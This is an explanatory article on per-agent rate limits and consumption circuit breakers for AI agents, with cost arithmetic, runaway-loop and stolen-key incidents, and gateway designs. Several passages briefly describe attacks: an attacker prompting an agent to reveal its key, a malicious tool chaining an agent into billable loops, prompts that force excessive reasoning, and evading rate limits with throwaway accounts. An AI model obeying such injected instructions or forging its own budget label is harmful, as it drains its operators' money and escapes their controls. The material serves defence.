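# Per-agent rate limits and circuit breakers triggered by unusual consumption

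## What are per-agent rate limits and consumption circuit breakers?

Per-agent rate limits and consumption circuit breakers are controls that slow an AI agent or shut it off when it uses too much. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps, using tools to do things like search a database, run code or send an email. Nearly every step costs money or uses computing power. The controls count what each agent uses and act when the count exceeds a ceiling or rises too far above that agent's usual level. Operators of websites and data centres have long limited ordinary programs in much the same way, but agents are harder to limit because nobody fixes in advance how many steps a task will take. The model determines that as it works, and it works faster than a person can check.

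To measure each agent's consumption separately, an operator needs to give each one its own agent identity, which is an account or credential (a key or pass that lets it use a service) that only that agent uses. The agent's consumption is whatever that identity uses in a period, measured in requests, tool calls, computing time, money or tokens, which are the units of text that a model reads or writes and that providers bill for. Cloudflare (2026), a network company that sells spending controls, says it is common among the hundreds of companies it has spoken with for every engineer to work through one shared key, so when the invoice arrives at the end of the month, nobody can tell whether a research team, an intern or a runaway job ran it up.

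### From one request to hundreds of calls

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the person's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One instruction from a person can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the provider bills for the model call that follows each round of them.

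Some agents also start sub-agents, which run their own loops in parallel. In describing its cost-control system TokenOps, Microsoft calculates the number of model calls in a run by multiplying the depth of the loop by the number of parallel sub-agents. Ten sub-agents running 30 steps each make 300 calls.

The calls also get longer, because Codex and agents like it resend the whole history each time. If the opening prompt has p tokens and each round adds a more, then n calls read np + an(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. For example, a hypothetical agent that processes a company's invoices makes eight model calls per invoice. The opening prompt is 3,000 tokens, and each round adds 500, of which the model writes 250 and a tool returns 250. The agent therefore reads 38,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for every invoice, so at its usual ten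 invoices an hour it uses 400,000 tokens an hour. Those ten invoices take eighty calls. If a single troublesome invoice took eighty calls in one unbroken conversation, it would use 1.84 million tokens.

Providers limit this growth by caching. Bolin explains that when a new prompt begins with exactly the text of the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation, so the work of running the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. Costs still remain high. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 software-repair problems and found that a task consumed, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Reading prompts made up most of the cost even with caching. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports figures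 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks. In OWASP's figures, a long session costs roughly $0.001 for the first turn and about $0.50 by the hundredth. No single request in such a session is large enough to trigger a limit on requests.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the ways an agent's loop can end: the agent reaches its goal, exhausts a budget or refuses to go on. An agent that does none of these and repeats steps without progress is in a runaway loop. The common toolkits for building agents include a guard against this. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) cites the OpenAI Agents SDK, which raises an error after a set number of turns, and similar caps in LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. It argues that a cap helps only if it covers the path along which the loop repeats.

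Even a well-placed cap on steps doesn't limit the size of each step, and Microsoft points out that one reasoning-heavy step can use thousands of tokens. The cap also runs inside the agent's own program, so it can't stop a thief who copies the agent's credential and uses it from another machine. The thief might want free computing, or might be attempting a denial of wallet attack, which makes the victim pay for large amounts of computing. A control outside the agent that counts everything charged to the agent's identity can catch both the thief and a runaway loop.

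### Rate limits, budgets and throttles

A rate limit caps consumption per unit of time, while a budget caps total consumption for a task, a session or a billing period. *Rate limits*, a guide from Anthropic for developers who pay to use its models, distinguishes spend limits, which cap monthly cost, from rate limits, which cap the number of requests over a defined period. Both apply to a whole organization, and customers can set further limits for the workspaces inside it. An operator who wants a limit for each agent has to arrange that separately.

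A rate limit can't replace a budget, or the reverse, because the first restricts how fast a program makes requests and the second restricts how much it spends in total. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial from another network company, gives each engineer's key a budget of $400 a month and a rate limit of 500 requests a minute. With only the rate limit, a program could make 21.6 million requests in thirty days. With only the budget, it could spend the $400 in an afternoon, and the key would then stay blocked until the next month unless somebody raised the budget.

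Microsoft goes further and argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the run has finished. This applies to a cap enforced only once the bill arrives, but less to Cloudflare's, which calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and updates the total in real time. Even a cap that updates this quickly lets one runaway agent use up the rest of the month's budget, so Microsoft's objection still matters in practice.

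Cloudflare can count this way because its product is a gateway, a server that requests pass through on their way to the model provider. A gateway can also refuse requests. Throttling an agent means delaying or refusing some of its requests, which slows it down but leaves it running. A web service that refuses a request for this reason usually returns a standard error, "429 Too Many Requests", and the program can try again later. A common mechanism is the token bucket, a store of credits that each request draws from and that refills at a steady rate.

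### The circuit breaker and its reversal

A circuit breaker is blunter than a rate limit because, once some condition is met, it "trips" and blocks all further requests until something or someone resets it. The name comes from the household switch that cuts off the current when a fault occurs. The programmer Michael Nygard popularized the software version in his book *Release It!*

Martin Fowler's essay *Circuit Breaker* (2014) presents a small circuit breaker in code. The breaker sits between a calling program and a remote service that may fail or hang, and it is always in one of three states. In the closed state, requests pass through, as current flows through a closed switch. The breaker counts failures and resets the count to zero after each success. When the count reaches a threshold, five in Fowler's example, the breaker moves to the open state, where every request returns an error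 at once without reaching the service. After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one trial request through. It closes if the trial succeeds; otherwise it reopens and the wait starts over. This keeps the caller from tying up resources while waiting for answers that will not come, and it reduces traffic to the struggling service.

This design protects a caller from a failing service, whereas a consumption circuit breaker protects a working service, and whoever pays for it, from the caller. An agent in a runaway loop may get a valid answer to every request, so Fowler's breaker, which resets its failure count after each success, would never trip. The agent version therefore counts consumption instead. NHIMG's *Circuit breaker*, a glossary entry from a group concerned with the accounts that software uses, defines it as a hard stop when an agent exceeds limits on call rate,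 call count or high-risk actions.

The reset also changes, because a successful trial request is good evidence that a broken service has recovered but poor evidence that a runaway agent has, since the agent's requests will probably keep succeeding either way. TokenOps, as Microsoft describes it, therefore has no half-open state. Once its breaker trips for a run, it blocks every later call until an operator resumes the run.

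Sources use the term "circuit breaker" differently. NHIMG reserves it for controls that weigh the pattern of calls and the sensitivity of each action, and considers it wrong to use it for a throttle that only counts requests. For consumption, it is more useful to distinguish rate limits from breakers by what happens after an agent crosses the threshold. A rate limit lets the agent through again once enough time has passed, while a breaker stays open until it is reset. By that test, some products sold as budgets are partly breakers. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses a service when estimated costs exceed the budget and keeps it paused until a person lifts the cap or the next budget period begins.

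### Fixed and relative limits, alerts and enforcement

The threshold can be fixed or relative. A fixed limit is an amount, such as 2 million tokens an hour. A relative limit is a multiple, such as five times, of the agent's baseline, which is the level of consumption the operator considers normal for it. Both limits give the same number for the invoice agent, but they can differ widely for other agents. A research agent that normally uses 3 million tokens an hour would hit the fixed limit in an ordinary hour. A small agent that files support tickets and normally uses 10,000 tokens an hour could run at 200 times that level without exceeding the fixed limit, but the relative limit would stop it at 50,000.

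A relative limit requires a baseline, usually calculated statistically from the agent's past activity, which a new agent doesn't have. Fixed limits, such as the caps that Fastly and Google Cloud document, need no history. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a security service for accounts, takes the relative approach by determining a baseline for each agent's normal activity. Among other things, it flags a "sign-in spike", meaning more sign-ins than the agent usually makes. Sign-ins are only a rough proxy for consumption, since an agent can sign in once and then consume resources all day.

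Entra's flag is also, by itself, only an alert. It informs a person, whereas an enforced limit slows or stops the agent whether or not anyone is watching. All of Entra's detections for agents run offline, after the activity, and a flagged agent is blocked only if the customer has set up an access policy to do so or an administrator disables it by hand. Fastly's tutorial sets both an alert and an enforced limit on one key. The account's administrators receive an email at $300, and requests stop at $400.

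A false alert does little harm, so alerts can be sent early. Google Cloud sends emails at 50, 80 and 100 percent of the budget and pauses the service only when spending exceeds the budget. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running many programming agents at once, recommends a warning at 80 percent of a limit, throttling at 90 and a halt at 100. In one of its case studies, a runaway agent had used about $15 of tokens before anyone detected it.

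### One bad hour for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent's requests pass through a gateway that throttles them at twice the baseline and trips a circuit breaker at five times the baseline. At 14:00, when the hourly count resets, a supplier's invoice arrives as a scan that the agent's reading tool cannot handle. The tool returns garbled text, the model calls the tool again, and the agent repeats this loop, making one model call every twenty seconds.

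The gateway adds the tokens from each call to the agent identity's count for the hour and divides the total by the baseline of 400,000. At 14:17, the fifty-first call takes the count past 800,000. The gateway throttles the agent to one call a minute and sends an alert, but nobody reads it. At 14:50, the eighty-fourth call takes the count past 2 million and the breaker trips. The gateway then refuses everything the agent sends, and the identity stays suspended until a person reviews the case and resets it.

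Without the throttle, the breaker would have tripped 22 minutes earlier, at 14:28, after the same 2 million tokens. The throttle's only benefit here was the extra time for someone to step in. With neither control, the agent would have consumed 8.6 million tokens by 15:00.

The same thresholds work less well on the last day of the month, when sixty invoices arrive in an hour. To keep up, the agent would have to work on several at once and use 2.4 million tokens, six times its baseline. The gateway slows it early in the hour, and if the count still passes 2 million, the breaker trips, even though every call was useful. A throttle or trip that halts legitimate work is called a wrongful stop, or false positive. Microsoft's designers treat this risk as a reason to make halting the last resort. TokenOps first tries to steer a costly run by switching it to a cheaper model or shortening its prompt.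 Fastly advises setting the hard stop at a figure for which the operator would be willing to interrupt someone.

Every threshold is a compromise, because lowering it stops harm earlier but halts more legitimate work. Ordinary variation makes the choice harder. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task could differ by up to 30 times in tokens, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the invoice agent's operator raises the thresholds to throttle at seven times the baseline and trip the breaker at ten, the month-end work runs without interruption. However, the agent then uses 4 million tokens on the unreadable scan before the breaker trips, and a thief with the agent's credential could use six times the baseline all day without triggering either control.

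## What happens when nothing stops a runaway or stolen agent account?

With nothing to stop it, one runaway agent cost its owner about $50,000 in under an hour, and thieves using stolen credentials left one company with a bill of nearly $1 million. Most accidents that users report publicly cost far less. A limit set at a multiple of normal use could have caught these cases only if consumption rose well above normal, and only one of the large cases below has a published figure for normal use.

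### Accidents

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's security consultancy, describes the costliest accident. According to Help Net Security's summary, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, and nobody has estimated how much the disruption cost.

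*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the loop began. A global financial-services firm had given the agent read and write access to its billing databases so that it could resolve anomalies in the ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record, and each attempt cost money. No attacker was involved. Churchill argues that the agent kept trying, as its builders had designed it to, and that they had not set a limit that would stop it.

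The invoice agent's bad hour also began with a document that a tool couldn't handle, but that agent made three calls a minute. The accounting agent averaged more than 250 a minute, at roughly $3.30 each. It was spending about $830 a minute, so a breaker meant to hold the loss to $1,000 would have had to trip within 72 seconds. Help Net Security doesn't report the agent's usual consumption, so it is unknown how far above normal this was.

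This is a single incident that a consultancy chose to publish. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending between 2023 and April 2026. Khan selected 21 popular agent-building projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each project had either a setting for limiting cost or tokens, or a fault report with overspending in its title. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun. In another 28, the project's maintainers acknowledged that a control was missing or broken. The remaining 19 were requests for new controls and borderline cases.

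A second person relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels. The two labellers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they were sorting the reports into fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' comments and feature requests. The count of 63 confirmed incidents comes from a separate grouping by Khan, so the high agreement doesn't directly support that number.

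Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays each time, were the most common cause. They account for 27 of the 110 entries and appeared in 12 toolkits. Another 22 entries involved costs that users could not see properly, 13 involved prompts that kept growing, and 11 involved an agent handing work to several sub-agents that overspent a shared budget. These counts cover all 110 entries because Khan doesn't break down the causes for the 63 confirmed incidents alone. The two raters agreed only moderately about causes, with a kappa of 0.44, so the order is tentative.

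One entry supports the earlier point that a cap on steps does not limit the size of each step. An auxiliary model that monitored an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call, as many as the invoice agent uses in five hours.

The losses in the catalogue are small next to Mandiant's case. The largest, reported by one user, was about $2,150 and makes up most of the catalogue's dollar total. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault that made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly compact its own conversation history. Part of the gap probably exists because Khan looked on GitHub, where individual developers post their bills but a bank has little reason to. Khan notes that the sample is missing commercial products with private code and companies' internal fault reports.

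Khan says the catalogue shows that budget problems recur, not how often they occur. The search favoured projects where somebody had already complained, and nobody counted the agents that ran without trouble. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects, chosen without filtering for budget problems, and found candidate cases in 12 of them. Only one person coded that sample, often from little more than a title and a first comment. The result makes it less likely that the problem is confined to the original 21 projects, but it still gives no rate per agent or per hour of use. The yearly counts rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agents in use grew too, so the counts don't show whether the problem became more frequent per agent.

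Khan also found no case in which a control stopped an overrun before any user paid for it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely file a fault report when an overrun is stopped before they are charged.

Runaway bills also seem to be a small part of the damage agents do. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or acted without authority. About half involved deleted data or code. The number of financial cases is given as 10 in one place and 19 in another, and even these include trading agents that lost their owners' money.

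### Stolen keys

Thieves can consume far more than a looping agent because they can use a credential for many tasks at once. Security researchers call the use of stolen access to AI models "LLMjacking", after "large language model". Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains that the provider treats a thief's calls as ordinary use and bills the customer. In most of the published cases, the credential belonged to a project or a whole organization, so normal use in those cases means the combined use of everyone who shared it.

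The clearest comparison with normal spending comes from a team of three developers in Mexico. Between 11 and 12 February 2026, somebody obtained their key to Google's Gemini models and, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026), ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The team normally spent about $180 a month, or about $12 every two days, so the thief was spending at roughly 6,900 times the usual rate. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* gives a 455-fold increase because it compares the two days of theft with a full month of normal use.

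If the thief spent at an even pace, they would have used up a normal month's spending about every six minutes. A breaker set at $1.25, five times the team's hourly baseline, would have reached its threshold in about three seconds if the count was up to date. The story rests on a Reddit post by one of the developers, who said that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. The Daily Perspective reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys exposed online, so the same thing could happen to others.

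Google's investigators have seen larger bills. They reported charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some victims before the organizations cut off the thieves' access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Infor.pl identifies the investigators' report as *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026.

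Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes the most striking case, in which one thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and the victim was left with nearly $1 million in token costs. That would be about $2 a call. Infor.pl's account is less definite, since it attributes the bill to the service that resold the stolen access and does not tie it to those eight hours. Neither account gives the victim's normal consumption, but 500,000 calls in eight hours is more than 17 a second, while the invoice agent makes only 80 an hour.

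In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had not been using the AI service, and the intruders switched it on with stolen keys. Normal consumption was therefore zero, so a limit of five times normal would also have been zero. Without a usable baseline, a victim would have needed a small fixed limit or an alert when anyone switches on an AI service, either of which would have worked from the first minute. Mandiant's advice to defenders begins with watching for AI services being switched on.

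A rate limit did eventually restrict one attack in May 2026, which the security company CrowdStrike investigated. According to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling held back the rest. The attacker appeared to be relaying many of the requests through the victim's account for paying customers.

### The resale market

Those customers help explain why stolen keys generate so much traffic. A reseller can pass along work from hundreds of subscribers, more than one thief would have alone. Google's investigators found groups that specialize in breaking into companies and others that run "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys, meter their use and sell access to them. Jet Night, the mixer behind the 500,000 calls, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. The investigators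 believe it could profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

Other sellers also undercut the official prices. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent off. Researchers uncovered it around the turn of the year. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, mentions discounts of up to 97 percent and sellers who promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account. A seller with replacements ready has little reason to use any one key sparingly. Demand has grown as well. The average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

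Some thieves plan around the victim's controls. Help Net Security reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off security alerts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on another group, which kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud to get around rate limits, and checked the victim's billing page to see how much the group had spent. Counting usage separately for each account would miss much of this, because every new account starts at zero. The victim would also need a count for the whole organization.

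### Theft that goes unnoticed

A thief who uses fewer tokens can go undetected for longer. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that an attacker using 2 billion tokens a day may show up as a spike, while one who doesn't automate heavy use might never be seen. If the invoice agent runs day and night, 2 billion tokens would be about 200 times its normal daily use, while 50 million would be only about five times. At a company with many busy agents, even 2 billion might not stand out.

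Something close to this happened at METR, an organization that tests AI models and their safety (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to require a Google login. The researcher had built the application largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its key, and used the key for three weeks. The credits the attacker used would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

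That is roughly $29,000 a day over three weeks, or about 70 percent of the daily rate in the Gemini case. For three developers who usually spent $6 a day, a sum like that was thousands of times normal. METR has not published its normal consumption, but it runs evaluations that use huge numbers of tokens. In another report, METR (2026) estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits on one investigation into how AI agents came to attack the software platform Hugging Face. That work took place months after the theft, so it can't serve as a baseline for March, but it shows that METR's legitimate work can use about two-thirds as much as the thief did.

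METR gives several reasons for missing the theft. Its staff were used to heavy consumption and to streams of error messages about rate limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard did not show all users when the provider was refusing requests because of those limits. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill would have drawn attention to the problem. It also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. Staff eventually recognized that a large increase in use was not part of an evaluation, but METR doesn't say how large the increase was or when it first became visible. It has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

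The free credits were specific to METR, but other organizations could overlook a theft for similar reasons. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, writes in a blog post quoted by SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work, so it may be nobody's job to notice. Many companies also don't yet know what their normal AI usage looks like. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, thinks this is the best time for hackers to get in unnoticed, because businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use.

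### Why OWASP raised the risk from tenth to sixth

These accidents and thefts fall under what OWASP calls "unbounded consumption", where an AI application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses. OWASP raised this risk from tenth place to sixth in its 2026 list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP did this because of the resources and costs required to tackle the problem. SC Media links the move to growing concern about exhausted budgets as agents become more complex.

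The ranking combines a vote among practitioners with records of real incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a sponsor, says this is the first edition to weigh the vote against a large body of incident data. According to ReversingLabs, the vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders chose these weights because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. They say the incident data can still move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the vote.

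If the two rankings combine as a simple weighted average, a risk that voters rank one place below another must rank more than three places above it in the incident data to overtake it. The rise to sixth therefore mostly reflects how worried practitioners are, rather than how many agents ran away or keys were stolen. According to Invicti's summary, the incident record favoured misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh. For unbounded consumption, the summary mentions only a change in how OWASP describes the risk.

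The new description emphasizes cost asymmetry, where a request is cheap to send but expensive to answer. It also emphasizes attacks that drain models built to reason at length before replying. In an example from Singh's blog post, an attacker asks an ordinary question but tells the model to challenge its own reasoning from every possible angle, so the model uses far more tokens than the question needed. The 2026 voters were therefore judging a slightly different risk from the one OWASP had ranked tenth a year earlier.

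## What should be counted, and how is it tied to one agent?

A question that makes a model reason for ten times as long as usual still counts as one request, so an operator who counts only requests would miss the attack in Singh's example. Counting only tokens would miss other failures. The AWS announcement *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that any single measure leaves a way to exhaust a service without reaching a limit. In its examples, a retry loop increases the number of requests, heavy reasoning increases the number of tokens, and a long research session keeps a connection open with little traffic.

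An operator can count at least six quantities for each agent.

| Quantity | Failure it reveals | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A fast retry loop | A slow loop, or a few enormous prompts |
| Tokens | Long prompts, long replies, heavy reasoning | Overuse of paid tools that involve no model |
| Money | Heavy use of expensive models | Use of anything without a known price |
| Tool calls | Repeated calls to one tool | A loop that moves between tools |
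| Simultaneous calls | Too many sub-agents at once, or calls that hang | A loop that makes one call at a time |
| Growth per step | A tool that returns far too much text | A loop that adds a little text each time |

Simultaneous calls need their own count because a request count doesn't reflect how long each request lasts. In Amazon's AgentCore gateway, a request that finishes in 50 milliseconds and one that streams its reply for 90 seconds each count as one, according to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*. Under a connection limit, each request occupies a slot until its reply is complete, and the gateway refuses new requests while every slot is full. This restrains an agent that starts fifty sub-agents at once, but it doesn't stop an ordinary runaway loop, which needs only one slot.

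Tool calls are harder to count usefully. Zuplo, a company that sells gateways, publishes sample code that counts how often an agent sends the same type of request to the same address and refuses more once the count passes a threshold. The code ignores the parameters of each request, so a loop that varies them slightly still adds to the count. However, an agent's ordinary model calls may also all go to one address, and the threshold then has to be higher than the number of calls that normal work needs. A loop can also spread across tools. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool tells the agent to verify its answer with a second tool, whose answer sends the agent on again, so the total number of calls climbs while the count for each tool stays low.

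Growth per step is the difference in length between one prompt and the next. A sudden jump suggests that a tool has returned too much. Tracking growth would not have revealed the invoice agent's loop over the unreadable scan, because each call added the same 500 tokens as a normal one.

### Why request counts mislead

As shown above, an agent that resends its history reads N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2 tokens over N calls, where P is the length of the opening prompt and T is the number of tokens each call adds. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula to explain how a tool's output keeps costing money long after the tool finishes.

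With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, a conversation of 50 calls uses 1.325 million input tokens and one of 100 calls uses 5.15 million, so doubling the requests nearly quadruples the tokens. The input grows from 2,000 tokens on the first call to 101,000 on the hundredth. Splitting the same 100 calls into ten fresh conversations of ten calls each would reduce the total to 650,000 tokens, but a request counter would show 100 in both cases.

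Khan, whose catalogue of overspending agents appeared above, also tested how well a cap on steps controls spending. Khan reproduced a real retry loop in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, gave each its usual kind of step limit, and compared the spending with a target of $0.0054. Spending reached as much as 1,395 percent of the target with an Anthropic model, which wrote longer replies. Khan chose both the step limits and the target, so the test shows that spending can far exceed a target despite a step cap, but not how large the overrun usually is.

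Request limits also miss slow loops. An example in AWS's *Rate limit metrics* allows each caller 300 requests and 50,000 tokens a minute. The invoice agent made three calls a minute while stuck on its scan, so it would have stayed far below the request limit. It would have passed 50,000 tokens in the tenth minute, but only because its prompts kept growing.

Suppose instead that a scheduler restarts the task after every failure, so each attempt starts over with the 3,000-token opening prompt and adds 250 tokens of output. Three attempts a minute use 9,750 tokens, and the loop can run indefinitely without reaching either limit. After a day it has used 14 million tokens and processed no invoices. Its hourly consumption of 585,000 tokens is only about 1.5 times the baseline, so a throttle at twice the baseline wouldn't stop it either. The operator would have to compare consumption with the number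 of invoices finished to notice this loop.

Counting over a longer period catches some slow loops. AgentCore limits tokens only by the minute, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute allows 72 million a day, 7.5 times what the invoice agent normally uses when it runs around the clock. Zuplo recommends adding longer-term quotas to short-term limits. Lowering the per-minute limit would be a poor substitute because, according to Zuplo, a healthy agent may make 10 to 50 calls within seconds and then do nothing for minutes.

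### Tokens or money

Tokens are a better guide to cost than requests, but the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. The agentgateway guide *Rate limit token budgets* uses the example of a budget of 100,000 tokens a day for a model that charges $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. If the tokens are split evenly between reading and writing, the budget costs $4.50 a day. It would cost $3 if the model only read and $6 if it only wrote, and switching models could change the cost much more.

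Caching widens the gap. Khan notes that Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, while agentgateway counts cached tokens in full. If the provider had cached everything except the newest text in each prompt of the hundred-call conversation, the 5.15 million tokens would cost about as much as 606,000 at the normal price, excluding any charge for writing to the cache. A token limit that counted them in full would overstate the agent's cost by a factor of more than eight.

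For each attack session, Zhang and colleagues divided the total number of tokens read by the number in the first prompt, and separately calculated the cost at list prices. The largest ratio was 14,293. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless session. A company that watches its monthly bill would not notice $3.40, so a spending limit has to apply to a single session or agent to be useful against these attacks.

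Gateways also have to estimate how much an agent spends. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes its cost figures as best-effort estimates and refers customers to the provider for the exact bill. Tokens have an advantage for comparing an agent with its own past because price changes don't affect them. Money is the better unit for capping a loss, provided the gateway has an up-to-date price for everything the agent uses.

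### One credential per agent

None of these counts helps much if several agents share a credential. In an example from Cloudflare, a code-review bot uses 5 million tokens in a week and a documentation generator uses 500,000. Suppose the two share a key and a fault makes the generator use ten times its usual amount. The key's total rises from 5.5 million to 10 million, about 1.8 times normal, so a limit set at twice the baseline isn't triggered. A stricter limit would stop both agents, even though the code-review bot was working properly. With separate credentials, the operator would see the tenfold rise in the generator's use and could restrict it alone.

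An operator can partly make this separation with Cloudflare's gateway. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* (Lu, Johnson and Kumar) describes putting the gateway behind Cloudflare Access, the company's login service. A person signs in through their employer's usual identity system, and the gateway adds their verified ID to each request they send, under the label "cf.user_id". Cloudflare reserves labels that begin with "cf.", so the person's own software cannot supply a false one.

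The operator can then write a spending rule that splits by this label, which gives each user a separate budget. Before forwarding a request, the gateway checks every applicable rule and refuses the request if any of their budgets has run out.

This works for a coding agent that runs under an engineer's login, but an agent that runs by itself has no login. Cloudflare can issue such an agent its own named credential, but requests made with it have no "cf.user_id" because they don't represent an individual user. A rule based on that label therefore can't give the agent a budget. Cloudflare's documentation suggests splitting the budget for agents by a custom label such as "agent_id", which the operator's software attaches to each request.

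The gateway accepts custom labels without checking them, and every new value gets a new budget. A faulty or hijacked agent that could write its own label might therefore start a new budget with each request. The operator can prevent this by having a separate program attach the label where the agent can't change it. A second rule covering all agents together would limit the damage if that failed.

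AgentCore takes the caller's identity from the signed credential sent with a request, which is harder to forge. However, AWS warns in *Add rate limits to a gateway* that the gateway lets a request through if the limiting service is unavailable or if the gateway cannot determine a value the limit depends on, such as the caller's identity. A request with no usable agent name could therefore pass without any per-agent limit. AWS advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security.

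Default settings can also charge the wrong party. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, assigns a new key's spending to whoever created it. If a developer creates a key for a production agent and forgets to reassign it to the team, the agent draws on the developer's personal budget. A spike in the agent's spending then looks like heavy use by the developer, and blocking the developer's spending stops the agent.

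Separate credentials also let administrators cut off one agent quickly. In *OpenPort Protocol*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose rules for giving agents access to business software. Each integration gets a key that an administrator can revoke, and revocation must take effect immediately everywhere the key works. The rules also require rate limits even for requests that look valid, on the assumption that keys will sometimes leak.

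### How sub-agents share identity and money

An agent often works for a person and may start sub-agents, so the operator has to decide whose usage each request counts toward. In AgentCore, this depends on which credential the agent uses. If the agent exchanges the user's credential for one that lets it act on the user's behalf, its requests count toward the user's limits. If it obtains its own credential, the user's limits don't apply, and AWS tells operators to add a limit for the agent.

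The same choice arises for sub-agents. If they use the parent's credential, the parent's limit covers the whole group's combined consumption, but the operator can't tell which sub-agent used too much. If each has its own credential, the operator can tell, but ten sub-agents that each get the parent's full limit can together use ten times as much as the parent could alone.

Two layers of limits solve this. In one AWS example, a group of users can make 100 requests a minute in total and each member can make 20, and every request has to satisfy both limits. An operator could treat a parent agent and its sub-agents as such a group.

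The parent can also divide its budget among the sub-agents in advance. Khan built a program in which a budget can be split into two parts that add up to the original, after which nobody can spend the original. Fixed shares guarantee that total spending stays within the parent's budget, but one sub-agent may run out while another has money left. A shared pool avoids that, but some sub-agents can use up money that others need. When Khan let four sub-agents draw on a shared $0.05, first come, first served, they completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls and spent $0.04 in total.

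### Reserving the cost before the call

A limit that counts a call only after it has finished will let through at least one call too many. According to agentgateway, a request that uses 1,200 tokens succeeds under a limit of 1,000 tokens a minute, and the gateway refuses only the requests that follow. One oversized call rarely matters much, but many simultaneous calls can exceed a limit by far more, because all of them may pass the check before the gateway has recorded the cost of any. Cloudflare acknowledges that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed its spend limits for this reason. An agent with $1 left that starts twenty calls at 50 cents each could spend $10.

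The remedy is to reserve an estimated amount before the call and settle the difference afterwards. AgentCore does part of this. Before it forwards a request, it estimates how many tokens the prompt contains and deducts them from the caller's limit. When the reply arrives, the provider reports the actual input and output token counts, and the gateway corrects its count.

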